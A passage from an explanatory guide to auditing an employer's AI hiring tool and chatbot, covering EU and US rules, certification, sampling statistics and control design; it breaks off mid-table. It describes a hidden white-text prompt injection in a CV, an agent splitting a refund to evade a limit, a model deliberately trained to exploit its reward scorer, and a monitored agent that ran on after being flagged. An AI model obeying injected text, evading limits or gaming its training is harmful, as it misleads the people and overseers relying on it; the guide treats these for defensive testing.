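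Testing for bias by ethnic group requires data that the GDPR specially protects. The July regulation lets deployers of high-risk systems use such data exceptionally, where it is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The employer must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. It must also restrict and document access, delete the data afterwards, and keep other parties from accessing it. That last condition could make it difficult to share the data with an outside testing firm, so the auditor should ask the lawyers before she hires one. The same article does not require deployers to test for bias, but if the employer has promised quarterly comparisons by group, the auditor can use that promise as her criterion.

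The Act also requires a fundamental rights impact assessment before some high-risk systems go into use. This requirement applies mainly to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers of certain credit and insurance systems. A private employer normally does not need one for a hiring tool, although the GDPR may still require a data protection impact assessment. An auditor using a generic AI Act checklist could easily report the fundamental rights assessment as missing when her employer was never required to do one.

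### Who checks the vendor

Before a provider sells a high-risk system, it must complete a conformity assessment, which establishes whether the system meets the Act's requirements for risk management, data, technical documentation, logging, instructions, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The type of system determines whether an outside assessor takes part, as the European Commission's *Article 43* text and the July amendment set out. This assessor, called a notified body, is an organisation designated for the task by a national authority.

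| System | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Hiring, education, credit scoring and other listed uses except biometrics | The provider |
| Biometric system whose provider fully applied the EU's harmonised standards | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
| Biometric system whose provider applied them only in part, or had no standards or common specifications to apply | A notified body |
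| Safety component of a regulated product | Whoever the law on that product requires |

The vendor of the ranking tool therefore assesses itself. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, the vendor verifies that its quality management system meets the Act, examines its own technical documentation against the requirements, and checks that it designed and developed the tool as that documentation describes. It then signs a declaration of conformity. An outside assessment is more demanding. Under the European Commission's *Annex VII* text, the notified body examines the quality management system and the technical documentation, then keeps the approved quality system under surveillance.

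Some product laws let manufacturers skip the notified body. Under the July regulation, they may do so only if they have also applied harmonised standards or common specifications that cover all the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Adding AI to a product does not by itself mean the manufacturer must use an outside assessor.

Self-assessment has a weakness, because the vendor earns nothing until the tool passes. The Act provides for this by allowing the Commission to extend outside assessment to hiring tools and the other listed uses later, taking into account how well self-assessment works and whether notified bodies have the capacity. Meanwhile, the employer's auditor should treat the declaration as a claim by the seller. She can ask for the test results behind it and check whether recruiters use the tool as the declaration describes. For example, tests on applications for office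 jobs show little about how a tool ranks applicants for warehouse jobs.

A substantial modification requires a new assessment. Changes to a system that keeps learning do not count as substantial modifications if the provider planned and documented them in advance. When the provider announces a new version, the auditor should ask whether it repeated the assessment and, if not, why.

### Colorado's replacement law

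Suppose the employer also hires in the United States. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 that would have given an auditor plenty to examine, but it never took effect. It would have imposed a duty of reasonable care on developers and deployers of high-risk systems and required annual impact assessments, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. The law firm Lathrop GPM notes that businesses had criticised both the assessments and the law's broad risk-management obligations. The Colorado General Assembly's bill record, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), shows that lawmakers introduced a replacement on 1 May 2026. The governor signed it on 14 May, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). The replacement takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless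 a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company x.AI delays it.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* focuses on what people are told about automated decisions. It applies when a tool's output affects the outcome of a decision about, for example, a job, a loan or a home, and is more than a trivial factor in it. The bill gives ranking as one example. An employer must tell applicants beforehand that it uses such a tool. Within 30 days of rejecting someone, it must describe the decision and the tool's role in plain language and explain how to ask for more information. A rejected applicant may also correct inaccurate personal data and ask for a human to reconsider the decision, as far as that is commercially reasonable.

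The employer's existing review does not fulfil this last duty, because it happens before the rejection and the applicant's right arises afterwards. The law also defines "meaningful human review" unusually precisely. The reviewer must be trained, have the authority to change the decision, and have enough information to understand the tool's purpose, its limits and the main factors behind the result. They must also consider the relevant primary evidence available and avoid defaulting to the system's output. An auditor could borrow this definition when checking recruiters in Europe, where Article 26 leaves more to interpretation.

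For Colorado, the auditor drops the annual impact assessment and the risk programme from the legal criteria in the audit plan and adds tests of notices, deadlines and records. She might sample 60 rejections of Colorado applicants and compare the date of each decision with the date the employer sent the explanation. If the employer sent 52 explanations within 30 days, sent five late and never sent the other three, she has a finding that needs little interpretation. She would also check that the employer keeps records for at least three years and can tell which applicants live in Colorado.

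These tests take less work than judging the quality of an impact assessment, but the auditor learns less about the tool from them. An employer could send every explanation on time while the tool ranked older applicants unfairly. Colorado's discrimination law still applies, and complying with the new law is no defence against a discrimination claim. A careful employer might therefore keep the impact assessment as its own policy, which would again give the auditor a criterion to check against. The new law also voids contract terms that shield a vendor or employer from paying for its own discriminatory acts, so she should look for such terms in the vendor's contract.

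Only the state's attorney general can enforce the new law. Penalties can reach $20,000 per violation, and the employer would usually get 60 days to correct one. Working papers that show when the employer found a late notice and what it did next could help it meet that deadline. The attorney general must issue detailed rules by 1 January 2027, so the auditor should leave room for them in her test plan.

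### California and the value of a real review

Two sets of California rules apply to the ranking tool. One comes from the state's privacy agency, which completed rules on automated decisions and risk assessments in September 2025. These took effect in January 2026, but employers already using automated tools for significant decisions such as hiring have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the part on those tools. Employers must give notice before using such a tool, explain on request how it reached a result, and in some cases let people opt out. They need not offer an opt-out in hiring if the tool works for its purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. If an employer relies on this exception, the auditor would want to see tests showing that the tool meets both conditions.

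The privacy rules on automated decisions apply only if technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. An employer stays outside them if a person knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. The test of the recruiters' review is therefore the most consequential in this audit, because it determines whether these duties apply at all. If an employer relies on that review but its recruiters approve rejections without reading them, it has broken its own policy and has probably also failed to give any of the notices the rules require.

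If the rules do cover the tool, the employer must also carry out a risk assessment, weighing the benefits of the processing against the risks to people's privacy. For processing that began before 2026 and continues, the employer must complete the assessment by 31 December 2027 and submit information about it to the agency by 1 April 2028. The auditor can check whether someone who knows the tool took part in the assessment, and whether the safeguards it describes exist.

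Separate employment rules from California's Civil Rights Council, in effect since October 2025, clarify that the state's ban on discrimination covers automated systems, including those that only assist a human. They also require employers to keep related records for four years.

| Rules | Start | Does a recruiter's review take the ranking tool out of scope? | How long to keep records |
|---|---|---|---|
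| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | 2 December 2027 | No | Logs for at least six months |
| Colorado, SB 26-189 | 1 January 2027 | No, if the ranking still affects the outcome | At least three years |
| California, privacy rules on automated decisions | 1 January 2027 for tools already in use | Yes, if the review is real | At least five years for risk assessments |
| California, employment rules | 1 October 2025 | No | Four years |

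European data protection law limits how long the employer may keep applicants' data, so the auditor should expect retention settings to differ from place to place and test each one. Neither state requires the employer to hire an outside auditor for the tool, whereas New York City's Local Law 144 requires one to check hiring tools for bias.

### What banks add

Banks were checking models long before most employers used them. In 2011 the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued SR 11-7, their guidance on model risk. It described model risk as possible losses or other harm from decisions based on wrong or misused models. Its central idea was effective challenge, meaning critical analysis by people who understand a model, have no stake in it, and have enough standing to get it changed.

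Under that guidance, banks had models validated by specialists who had not built them. These specialists examined whether a model's theory and data made sense, monitored it in use, and compared its predictions with what happened. Internal audit checked whether validation had taken place, whether the validators were independent, and whether the bank's list of models was complete, but did not repeat the validation. The employer could divide the work on the ranking tool in the same way.

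In April 2026 the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with revised guidance that lets banks fit their effort more closely to the risk of each model. The new guidance does not cover generative or agentic AI. A bank's auditor can still use it as a criterion for a credit-scoring model, but for an AI agent that handles customers' disputes she needs other criteria, most likely the bank's own policy and consumer protection law.

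### A certification audit under ISO/IEC 42001

If the employer wants a certificate for its AI management system, it can hire a certification body to audit that system against ISO/IEC 42001. It first has to decide whether the scope will include all 40 AI systems or, for example, only those that HR uses. A narrow scope costs less and is legitimate, but a customer who sees only a logo on the employer's website will not know that the chatbot was left out.

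The first stage is mostly a document review. The certifier's auditors read the AI policy, the risk assessments, the assessments of how systems affect people, and the records of internal audits and management reviews. They also read the statement of applicability, which lists the controls the employer has chosen, including those from the standard's annex, and explains why it chose them and left others out. The auditors use these documents to judge whether the employer is ready for the main audit. If nobody has assessed the ranking tool's impact on applicants, the certifier will raise this now, and the employer can postpone the main audit while it carries out the assessment.

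In the second stage, usually on site and sometimes partly remote, the auditors check whether people do what the documents describe. They interview staff and follow a sample of systems through the process. For the ranking tool, they might ask who approved the purchase, read the impact assessment, and check that HR carried out the quarterly comparison by group. They would want to see that someone acted on the results, but would not normally run the comparison themselves.

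The auditors report any failure to meet the standard as a nonconformity. One missing retest record would probably be minor, and the certifier can accept a plan to correct it. Having no working process for assessing impacts would be major, because it casts doubt on whether the employer's management system can achieve its purpose. The employer must correct a major nonconformity, and the certifier must verify the correction, before the certifier can issue a certificate. Someone at the certifier who did not take part in the audit makes the final decision.

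The certificate normally lasts three years. The certifier returns for a surveillance visit at least once in each of the next two years and examines part of the system, including earlier nonconformities, complaints and changes. It then does a full recertification audit before the certificate expires. If the employer replaces the ranking tool a month after a visit, nearly a year can pass before the certifier examines how the employer managed the change.

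Bodies that certify management systems must follow ISO/IEC 17021-1, and ISO/IEC 42006 adds requirements for those that certify AI management systems. An audit team must include people who understand AI technologies, their risks and their effects on people, so a team that knows only information security does not qualify. The certifier must also allow enough audit time for the organisation's size, its role as a developer or user of AI, and the complexity of its systems. These rules make it harder to sell a cheap certificate based on a day of reading policies. A buyer can check whether a national accreditation body has accredited the certifier under these standards.

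The certificate cannot show that the ranking tool is safe or lawful, because the standard lets the employer decide how much risk is acceptable and how to measure it. For example, the employer's procedure might call for action only when the tool recommends women at less than half the rate of men. If HR calculates the rates every quarter and records the results, the management system may be working as designed even though the tool recommends 30% of men and 16% of women. A certifier could question the threshold, but the standard contains no figure to replace it with.

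A certificate also has limited legal weight. The AI Act presumes that a system meets its requirements if the provider has followed harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request and which the EU cites in its Official Journal. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not give the vendor that presumption. The certificate can still save the employer's auditor some work, because she can ask for its scope, the statement of applicability and the latest audit report, and then spend less time checking policies and more time checking the tool.

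### The NIST framework

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework is free and voluntary, and NIST does not certify organisations that follow it. It groups its advice under four functions. Govern covers responsibilities and policies, Map covers a system's purpose and context, Measure covers testing, and Manage covers deciding what to do about the risks. Each function lists outcomes an organisation might aim for, such as having evaluated fairness and bias and documented the results.

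An organisation that fails a requirement of ISO/IEC 42001 has a nonconformity. NIST's framework instead lists outcomes and expects each organisation to select what fits, so ignoring one breaks no rule. That flexibility helps an employer starting from nothing, but it makes a statement such as "we align with the NIST framework" almost impossible to audit. The auditor can ask management which outcomes it has adopted, for which systems, and what would count as achieving them. For the ranking tool, "evaluate fairness" might become "compare recommendation rates by sex every quarter and investigate any ratio below 0.8". Once management approves that wording, the auditor can test it like any other policy.

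Colorado's 2024 law would have given companies another reason to adopt either framework, because following one could have formed part of a defence against enforcement. The replacement law contains no such defence, so the case for adopting a framework in Colorado now depends mainly on whether it helps the employer find problems.

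## Gathering evidence and testing the system

The auditor's main criterion is that a recruiter reviews every rejection, and the head of recruitment assures her this happens. That may be true, but the board can't rely on it until the auditor has evidence that would convince a sceptic.

### How strong each kind of evidence is

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) oversees the auditors of US listed companies. Its standard *AS 2201* ranks four ways of testing a control, from weakest to strongest: asking people about the control, watching them operate it, inspecting relevant documents, and re-performing it. To re-perform a control, the auditor carries it out again and compares the results.

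The standard covers financial reporting, but the order works for AI too, provided the auditor treats policies as weaker evidence than logs.

| Evidence, weakest first | What it can show about the recruiters' reviews | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Staff statements | Recruiters know the rule | They may describe the rule rather than their habits |
| Policies and training material | The employer requires a review | Recruiters may ignore the policy |
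| Observation | Recruiters are able to do a proper review | People take more care when an auditor is watching |
| Logs and other records | Who opened which application, and for how long | An open window does not prove that anyone read it |
| Re-performance | Whether a second reviewer reaches the same decision | The second reviewer may have the same blind spots |

The order is only a general guide. If the log shows only that a recruiter opened an application, watching her work for an hour may be more useful than reading a thousand log entries. The auditor might see her open 20 applications in separate tabs and then reject them all.

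Under the PCAOB's standard, asking people is never enough by itself to conclude that a control works. It generally takes less evidence to conclude that a control has failed. The auditor probably has a finding if a recruiter admits that she approves rejections without reading them and the log supports this, but if all 60 recruiters say they read everything, the auditor still has to check whether they do.

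Even experienced audit firms sometimes gather too little evidence. PCAOB (2013), a report on inspections carried out in 2010, found that in 46 of the 309 audits it covered, the firm lacked sufficient evidence for its opinion on a company's internal controls.

An auditor can make weak evidence easier to spot by labelling the evidence in her working papers. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes five labels for facts about an AI agent: measured, checked against the configuration, taken from a document, attested by the owner, or absent. The labels also make conflicts visible, such as a policy that gives an agent read-only access when the agent's account lets it change records.

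### What a sample of 60 rejections shows

The recruiters rejected 27,000 applicants last year. A computer search can find every application that nobody opened, but the auditor has to read the notes and history of the others to judge whether anyone considered them. She therefore draws 60 of the 27,000 rejections at random. Before looking at them, she writes down what will count as a sign of real review, such as several minutes spent on the CV or a note about the applicant's experience, and what won't, such as a standard phrase pasted into every record.

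She finds 9 rejections with no sign of real review, so her estimate for the year is 9/60, or 15%. Another random sample would probably give a slightly different figure, so she also reports a 95% interval of about 7% to 27%. If the true rate were at the bottom of that range, only 2.5% of samples would contain nine or more such rejections, and if it were at the top, only 2.5% would contain nine or fewer. Her best estimate for the whole year is 4,050 rejections with no sign of real review, with an interval of roughly 1,900 to 7,200.

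The policy requires a review of every rejection, so the nine cases show that recruiters did not fully follow it. The control could still have been effective, because the PCAOB accepts that an effective control may have some deviations. But if management had agreed before the audit to tolerate a failure rate of 5%, the auditor could conclude that the control did not operate effectively over the year, because the whole interval lies above 5%.

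She can't conclude that 4,050 people were wrongly rejected, since many would have failed a proper review. She also can't tell from the 15% why recruiters skipped reviews, but she might be able to tell from the dates. Half the year's rejections fall in the busy fortnight after graduate recruitment closes. Suppose 30 of the 60 sampled rejections come from that fortnight and include eight of the nine exceptions. If the failure rate were the same all year, a split at least this uneven would occur in about 2.6% of such samples. Workload is therefore a plausible cause, and the auditor can sample more rejections from that fortnight to check.

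Now suppose that she had found no exceptions in the 60. The estimate would be 0%, but she could easily have missed a rare problem. If a share *p* of all rejections lacks a real review, the chance that 60 random ones all pass is (1 − *p*)^60. At a failure rate of 2%, that chance is about 30%. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the rate at which the chance falls to 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 4.9%

With no exceptions, the auditor could say with 95% confidence that the failure rate was below about 4.9%. This just meets the 5% tolerance, but up to about 1,300 rejections could still have gone unreviewed, so the result would not support a claim that recruiters review every one. To lower the bound to 1%, she would need to test 299 rejections and find no exceptions. These calculations don't hold if the head of recruitment chooses the sample.

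The 51 rejections that passed show signs of review, but the reviews may have been poor. Hsu and colleagues suggest measuring how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject what an AI system proposes. They also describe planting harmless errors to see whether reviewers notice. The auditor could add 20 invented applications that the tool ranks far too low, making sure none affects a real decision. If recruiters catch 11, the catch rate is 55%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 32% to 77%. That estimate is too imprecise to base a target on, but it is enough to show that recruiters miss many bad rankings.

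### What each level of access allows

The auditor can test the recruiters because she has their records. How much she can learn about the tool depends on what the vendor lets her see. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish between access to a system's outputs, to its internal workings and to information about its development.

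| Access | What the auditor can do | What she can conclude | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs only ("black-box") | Submit applications and read the rankings | The tool fails in the cases where she found a failure | Whether it fails elsewhere, and why |
| Model internals ("white-box") | Examine the model's calculations and search them for weaknesses | Which information the model uses, and with more confidence that some failures are absent | Where the model learned a pattern |
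| Training data and development records ("outside-the-box") | Read the data, design decisions and earlier test results | Where a problem probably came from, and whether the developer knew of it | How the tool behaves now, unless she also tests it |

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, regard outputs as the minimum for an informative audit because they are concrete evidence about the system. The auditor can also repeat queries easily. She might submit 500 pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name. If the scores within a pair differ, she has found a problem, but matching scores are evidence only about those 500 pairs. The tool might still penalise women who have taken a career break.

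Nobody can try every possible input. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) adds that results based on outputs depend on the techniques the evaluator uses to bring out a behaviour. Asking the tool to explain its ranking doesn't solve this. Casper and colleagues report that language models' explanations of their decisions tend not to match how the models reached them.

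A specialist with access to the model's internals can see its weights (the numbers it learned in training) and the calculations it performs on each application. She can work out, rather than guess, which small changes to a CV would alter the score most. She can also test whether those calculations contain enough information to identify an applicant's sex. If they don't, that is stronger evidence that sex has no influence than any number of matched pairs. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that these methods are imperfect.

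Training data can help an auditor find the cause of a problem. *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers at the AI company Anthropic deliberately trained a model to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers during training. Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong. The three teams with access to the training data found the flaw after discovering a very small set of documents that explained it, while the team without the data did not find it. Anthropic warns against drawing strong conclusions from four teams, and real flaws may not be explained by a few documents in the training data.

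The employer's auditor can see the logs, settings and instructions that the employer controls, but not the model's weights or training data. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, call this "grey-box" access and consider it the most common position in practice. Casper and colleagues use the same term for a partial view of a model's internals, so a reader should check which meaning an audit report uses.

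Outside evaluators of the most capable models often see only the models' outputs, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) notes that internal teams may have full access, but this applies only to companies that build their own models. An internal auditor at a company that buys its AI systems can know less about the model than the vendor's junior engineers do.

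More access does not always help an auditor. *Auditing AI Behavior* (Diakopoulos, 2026) argues that access should match the scope of the audit. For example, an auditor could not learn from the model's weights whether recruiters reviewed rejections.

### Testing the ranking tool

**Accuracy by subgroup.** To measure accuracy, the auditor needs correct answers to compare with the tool's. She asks two experienced recruiters to judge 500 past applications without seeing the tool's rankings. They consider 200 of the applicants suitable, and the tool had ranked 32 of those (16%) too low for an interview. It missed 12 of the 120 suitable men (10%) and 20 of the 80 suitable women (25%). The 95% interval for the gap runs from about 4 to 26 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. This test differs from the impact ratio in New York City's bias audits, which compares how often a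 tool selects each group.

The result depends on the two recruiters' judgement. If they also undervalue women's experience, some suitable women are missing from the 80 and the true gap may be larger. Error rates are also less reliable for small groups. With only eight suitable applicants over 60, one extra error raises that group's error rate by 12.5 points.

**Robustness.** A robust system keeps working acceptably when its inputs or operating conditions change. Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, point out that evidence about one type of change does not establish robustness to others. The auditor therefore has to specify the change and the acceptable result. For example, she might require that no more than 2% of applicants move across the interview cut-off when their CVs are submitted as PDFs instead of Word files. If she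 submits 300 CVs in both formats and 12 applicants move across the cut-off, the rate is 4% and the tool fails. Even if it passed, she wouldn't know how it handles scanned CVs.

She can also compare accuracy before and after a change. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides accuracy under changed conditions by accuracy under normal ones and caps the score at 1. If the tool agrees with the recruiters on 84% of ordinary CVs but only 63% of CVs with reordered sections, it scores 0.75.

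A tool that worked last year may work less well now because the applicants, the jobs or the model have changed, a problem known as drift. To tell these causes apart, the auditor keeps a fixed set of 300 applications and resubmits it every quarter. If average scores fall for new applicants but not for the fixed set, the applicants have probably changed. If scores for the fixed set also change, somebody has altered the model or its settings. Neither result shows that accuracy has fallen, so she also needs recruiters to judge a new batch of applications from time to time.

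**Privacy.** The auditor checks whether people can use the tool to see personal data they shouldn't. She logs in as a recruiter in one country and tries to open applications from another, then asks for proof that deleted CVs are also gone from the vendor's copies. A model can also reveal information about its training data. In membership inference, a tester tries to work out whether that data included a particular person's record. Dehghantanha and Homayoun list this among the techniques for investigators with full access to a model, so the employer may have to ask the vendor for the test.

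To test security, the auditor assumes that someone wants the tool to fail. If the tool uses a language model, an applicant could hide white text on a white background telling it to rank the CV first. The auditor submits 50 CVs with and without such text and compares the rankings. A tool that handles spelling mistakes well may still fail this test, because accidents and attacks expose different weaknesses. The auditor also checks who can change the cut-off, the instructions and the model.

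### Testing language models and agents

The employer's customer chatbot can answer the same question differently each time, so the auditor has to ask it more than once. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of an agent that succeeds in 70% of attempts to rebook a flight. If the attempts are independent, it has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in three tries, but only a 34.3% (0.7³) chance of succeeding all three times. A vendor could truthfully advertise the 97%, so the auditor should ask for the chance that the agent succeeds every time, which is what customers need.

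Repeated runs also help an auditor tell erratic failures from consistent ones. Rabanser and colleagues score the consistency of each task as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed. A task that succeeds half the time scores 0, and one that always succeeds or always fails scores 1. Consistent failure is often easier to manage, because the employer can pass those tasks to a person. Rabanser and colleagues found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy across 15 models released over 24 months.

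More recent models still fail repeatedly on some kinds of task. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on multi-stage analytical work, gave 13 agents three attempts at each task. On tasks where the agent should have diverted the work, 11 of the 13 never got all three attempts at a task right, and the best agent did so on about 11% of these tasks. The same failures recurred across attempts, so running these agents again and taking the most common answer would not help much.

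The cheapest way to grade hundreds of answers is with a short program that checks facts, such as whether an answer gives the correct 30-day refund limit. If an agent reports that it cancelled an order, the program can check the database to confirm this. A program will struggle to recognise an accurate answer that misleads. People can grade such answers, and so can another language model. Rabanser and colleagues used a model to detect breaches of rules. If a model does the grading, the auditor should also have people grade a sample of the answers, and should report how often they agree with the model.

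**Adversarial testing.** Ordinary questions rarely reveal what happens when someone tries to misuse a system. Hsu and colleagues recommend testing with a mix of routine tasks, requests outside the agent's scope, attempts to induce forbidden actions, conflicting instructions, instructions hidden in outside material, and data or connection failures. If an employer lets an agent issue refunds of up to €100, for example, the auditor might ask for €150, hide an instruction in an invoice, and cut the connection to the payment system halfway through a refund.

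She then reports how many attempts she made, because finding no breach in 2,000 attempts is stronger evidence than finding none in 20. She should also report any serious breach separately. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an average can hide a rare but catastrophic failure.

**Action logs.** An agent can produce the right result in an unacceptable way. It might issue a correct refund after opening three other customers' records. The auditor finds this in the action log, which should list each tool the agent used, the account it acted under and what each tool returned. She compares those entries with the agent's permissions. She also notes blocked attempts, which show that the block worked but that the agent tried to do something it should not have.

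Some of this evidence disappears quickly. Dehghantanha and Homayoun advise investigators to collect the most short-lived evidence first, and note that systems rarely keep the full text that a model processed to produce an answer. For a planned audit, the auditor should ask the chatbot team to start saving that text before the audit period begins.

**Model updates.** A test result applies only to the combination of model, instructions, tools, permissions and data that was tested. Hsu and colleagues would give every result an expiry date and a list of changes that make it invalid. A new model is usually on the list. Providers also update models without telling customers, and Dehghantanha and Homayoun warn that the same input may then produce a different output. The auditor therefore records the version and date, saves her test questions, and runs them again after each update.

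The auditor should compare the results question by question. Suppose the chatbot answers 94 of 100 questions correctly both before and after an update. It may still have started getting five questions right and five others wrong, including one about a product recall. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) combines repeated runs with paired statistical tests, which compare the same task under two conditions, to separate such changes from ordinary variation between runs.

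### When the vendor withholds data

The auditor asks the ranking tool's vendor for its training data and its test results by sex. The vendor refuses, citing trade secrets. Her options then depend partly on the employer's contract with the vendor, which may be years old.

A general right to audit may lead to a long argument about what it includes. Specific rights are more useful, such as the right to a test account, test results by group and a full export of the logs. The employer could also require the vendor to keep the old version running for a month after an update, so that the auditor can compare the two versions.

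The vendor may depend on other companies. If it built the ranking tool on another developer's language model, it may not know what data that model was trained on or when it last changed. Diakopoulos points out that an auditor may therefore need access to several companies. Owotogbe and colleagues asked 128 practitioners to assess 43 robustness-audit requirements drawn from the research literature. The practitioners raised the same concern, and their comments led to a 44th requirement, on external components and suppliers.

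Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors could protect trade secrets by working on the developer's premises, or by running tests through an interface that doesn't let them copy the model. Confidentiality agreements like those in financial auditing could cover the remaining risks. A vendor with thousands of customers is unlikely to arrange this for one employer, but a group of customers might persuade it to admit a single auditor for all of them.

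The vendor may offer a report instead of testing. Hsu and colleagues accept vendor assessments as evidence but not as a substitute for testing the system a company runs, because the company's settings determine what the system can access and do. The auditor checks who wrote the report, which version they tested, and whether the settings and applicants in the test resemble the employer's.

Sometimes a vendor doesn't share test results because it has none. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) describes developers who regard documentation as optional and too slow for a fast-moving industry. The auditor should therefore ask whether the test results exist before negotiating access to them. Failing to compare results for men and women is more serious than refusing to share the comparison.

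The employer can still run its own tests. It has the applications, the rankings and recruiters who can judge the applications, so it only needs the vendor's permission to compare how the tool ranks suitable men and women. The auditor should check whether the licence gives that permission. These tests can show whether the tool ranks suitable women too low more often than suitable men, but probably not whether old hiring decisions in the training data are the cause.

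An auditor's conclusion has to reflect what she couldn't examine. In audits of financial controls, the PCAOB requires an auditor to decline to give an opinion, or to withdraw, when someone restricts the scope of her work. An internal auditor can usually report a narrower conclusion instead. She might write that the tool missed 25% of suitable women and 10% of suitable men in a test of 500 applications, and that she could not determine why because the vendor withheld its training data. She should not write that she found no evidence of a problem in the training data.

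### What a test of the model alone misses

The ranking tool is one step in a chain. An applicant uploads a CV to a web form, a program extracts the text, the tool scores it, the HR program displays the ranking, and a recruiter decides. A fault between any two steps can harm an applicant even if the tool ranks everything it receives correctly.

Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, reviewed research on audits that examine such connections. They screened 4,259 documents and kept 58. They also cite an earlier study in which about 57% of measures for responsible AI targeted the model and 3% the full system. Some of the 58 documents did not clearly distinguish between the two. One set out to audit systems that identify melanoma, but measured only how accurately the models classified images.

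The review identifies three places where connections can fail, and the employer's hiring process has all three:

- **Between parts of one system.** The web form cuts off every CV after two pages, so the tool never receives the early career of applicants with long work histories, many of whom are older. The vendor's tests used complete CVs and found nothing wrong.
- **Between the system and the people around it.** The HR program shows recruiters a rank but not the reason for it, so they have little basis for disagreeing.
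- **Between two AI systems.** The employer adds a language model that summarises each CV before the tool scores it. The summaries leave out part-time work, which the tool would have counted.

Davis and colleagues also looked for three qualities that matter when an auditor examines connections. Compatibility means the connected parts work together correctly, and 10.3% of the 58 documents assessed it. Completeness, assessed in 8.6%, means nothing necessary is missing, such as the third page of a CV. Oversight means someone has clear authority over a decision and uses it. Only 6.9% of the documents assessed oversight, although the employer's policy on rejections depends on it.

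The gap exists partly because auditors can't always get access to the connected parts, which often belong to different companies. Only 25.9% of the documents discuss involving outside vendors. Auditors of the hiring platform Pymetrics examined only one product because they could not get access to other tools.

These figures describe published research better than auditors' everyday practice. Almost two thirds of the documents propose an audit method rather than apply an existing one. The database searches took place in November 2024, and the review excluded technical standards. Internal auditors rarely publish their reports, so they may test connections more often than the literature suggests.

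The employer's auditor can find many connection faults with a walkthrough, a method from financial auditing in which an auditor follows one transaction from its start to the company's final records and questions the people who handle it on the way. For the ranking tool, she submits a test application through the public form and compares what leaves each step with what arrives at the next. She then repeats this with awkward cases, such as a four-page CV or a scan that the program can't read. If the program extracts no text, the tool may return a score of zero, which the HR program could display as a very poor result instead of a missing score.

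The auditor should also follow a recruiter's correction through to the applicant's final outcome. Suppose a recruiter overrules a low ranking on Tuesday and the HR program saves the change. That night, a scheduled update overwrites it with the tool's original ranking, and on Wednesday the applicant receives a rejection. The log contains a careful human review, and a test of the model alone would find nothing wrong, so the auditor discovers the fault only by checking what happened after the recruiter's decision was saved.

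## Designing safeguards, and how far an auditor may help

The auditor found no sign of real review in 9 of 60 sampled rejections, and the head of recruitment asks her how to fix the review. She probably knows more about its weaknesses than anyone else at the employer. But if she designs the replacement, she will be judging her own work at the next audit. How far she can safely help depends on what designing a control involves.

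### Controls that prevent, detect and correct

A preventive control stops a failure from happening or from reaching anyone. A detective control reveals a failure, and a corrective control limits or repairs the damage.

| Control | Type | Example at the employer | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release approval | Preventive | IT approves a new version of the ranking tool only after retesting it | The vendor updates the tool without telling IT |
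| Limit on an agent's permissions | Preventive | The payment system refuses any refund above €100 from the agent's account | The agent splits a €150 refund into two |
| Output filter | Preventive | A program blocks chatbot answers that contain another customer's data | It misses an unusual format, or blocks harmless answers |
| Human review | Detective, and also preventive if it comes before the decision takes effect | A recruiter checks each rejection before it goes out | The recruiter approves it without reading |
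| Drift alarm | Detective | IT gets a warning when scores for a fixed set of applications change | Nobody responds |
| Shutdown and rollback | Corrective | A manager suspends the tool or restores the previous version | The vendor no longer has the previous version |

The €100 limit is more reliable if the employer builds it into the payment system, where it applies whatever the agent does. If the limit is only in the agent's instructions, the agent might misapply them or obey a customer's message instead.

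Checking an agent's work after it has finished is often too late. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people can't reliably catch agents' errors by reviewing outputs alone, and that no test before launch can cover every sequence of actions. Somebody therefore has to supervise the agent while it runs. For instance, the refund agent could wait for a person's approval before it pays into a new bank account.

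Detection helps only if someone acts in time, so an auditor who tests only the alarm can pass a safeguard that responds too slowly. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident at OpenAI in which a monitoring system flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes. A person began to review it three minutes later, but the run continued for another 2.5 hours.

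Corrective controls are easy to leave unfinished. If the employer restores last month's version of the ranking tool, future applicants benefit, but applicants the faulty version ranked too low have already been rejected. To correct those rejections, the employer needs a record of which version ranked each applicant and someone with time to review those applications again.

### Specifying a control

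The specification of a control should state the risk, the owner, what sets the control off, what happens then, at what threshold, what record remains and how to test it. For the drift alarm, it might read like this:

| Element | Drift alarm for the ranking tool |
|---|---|
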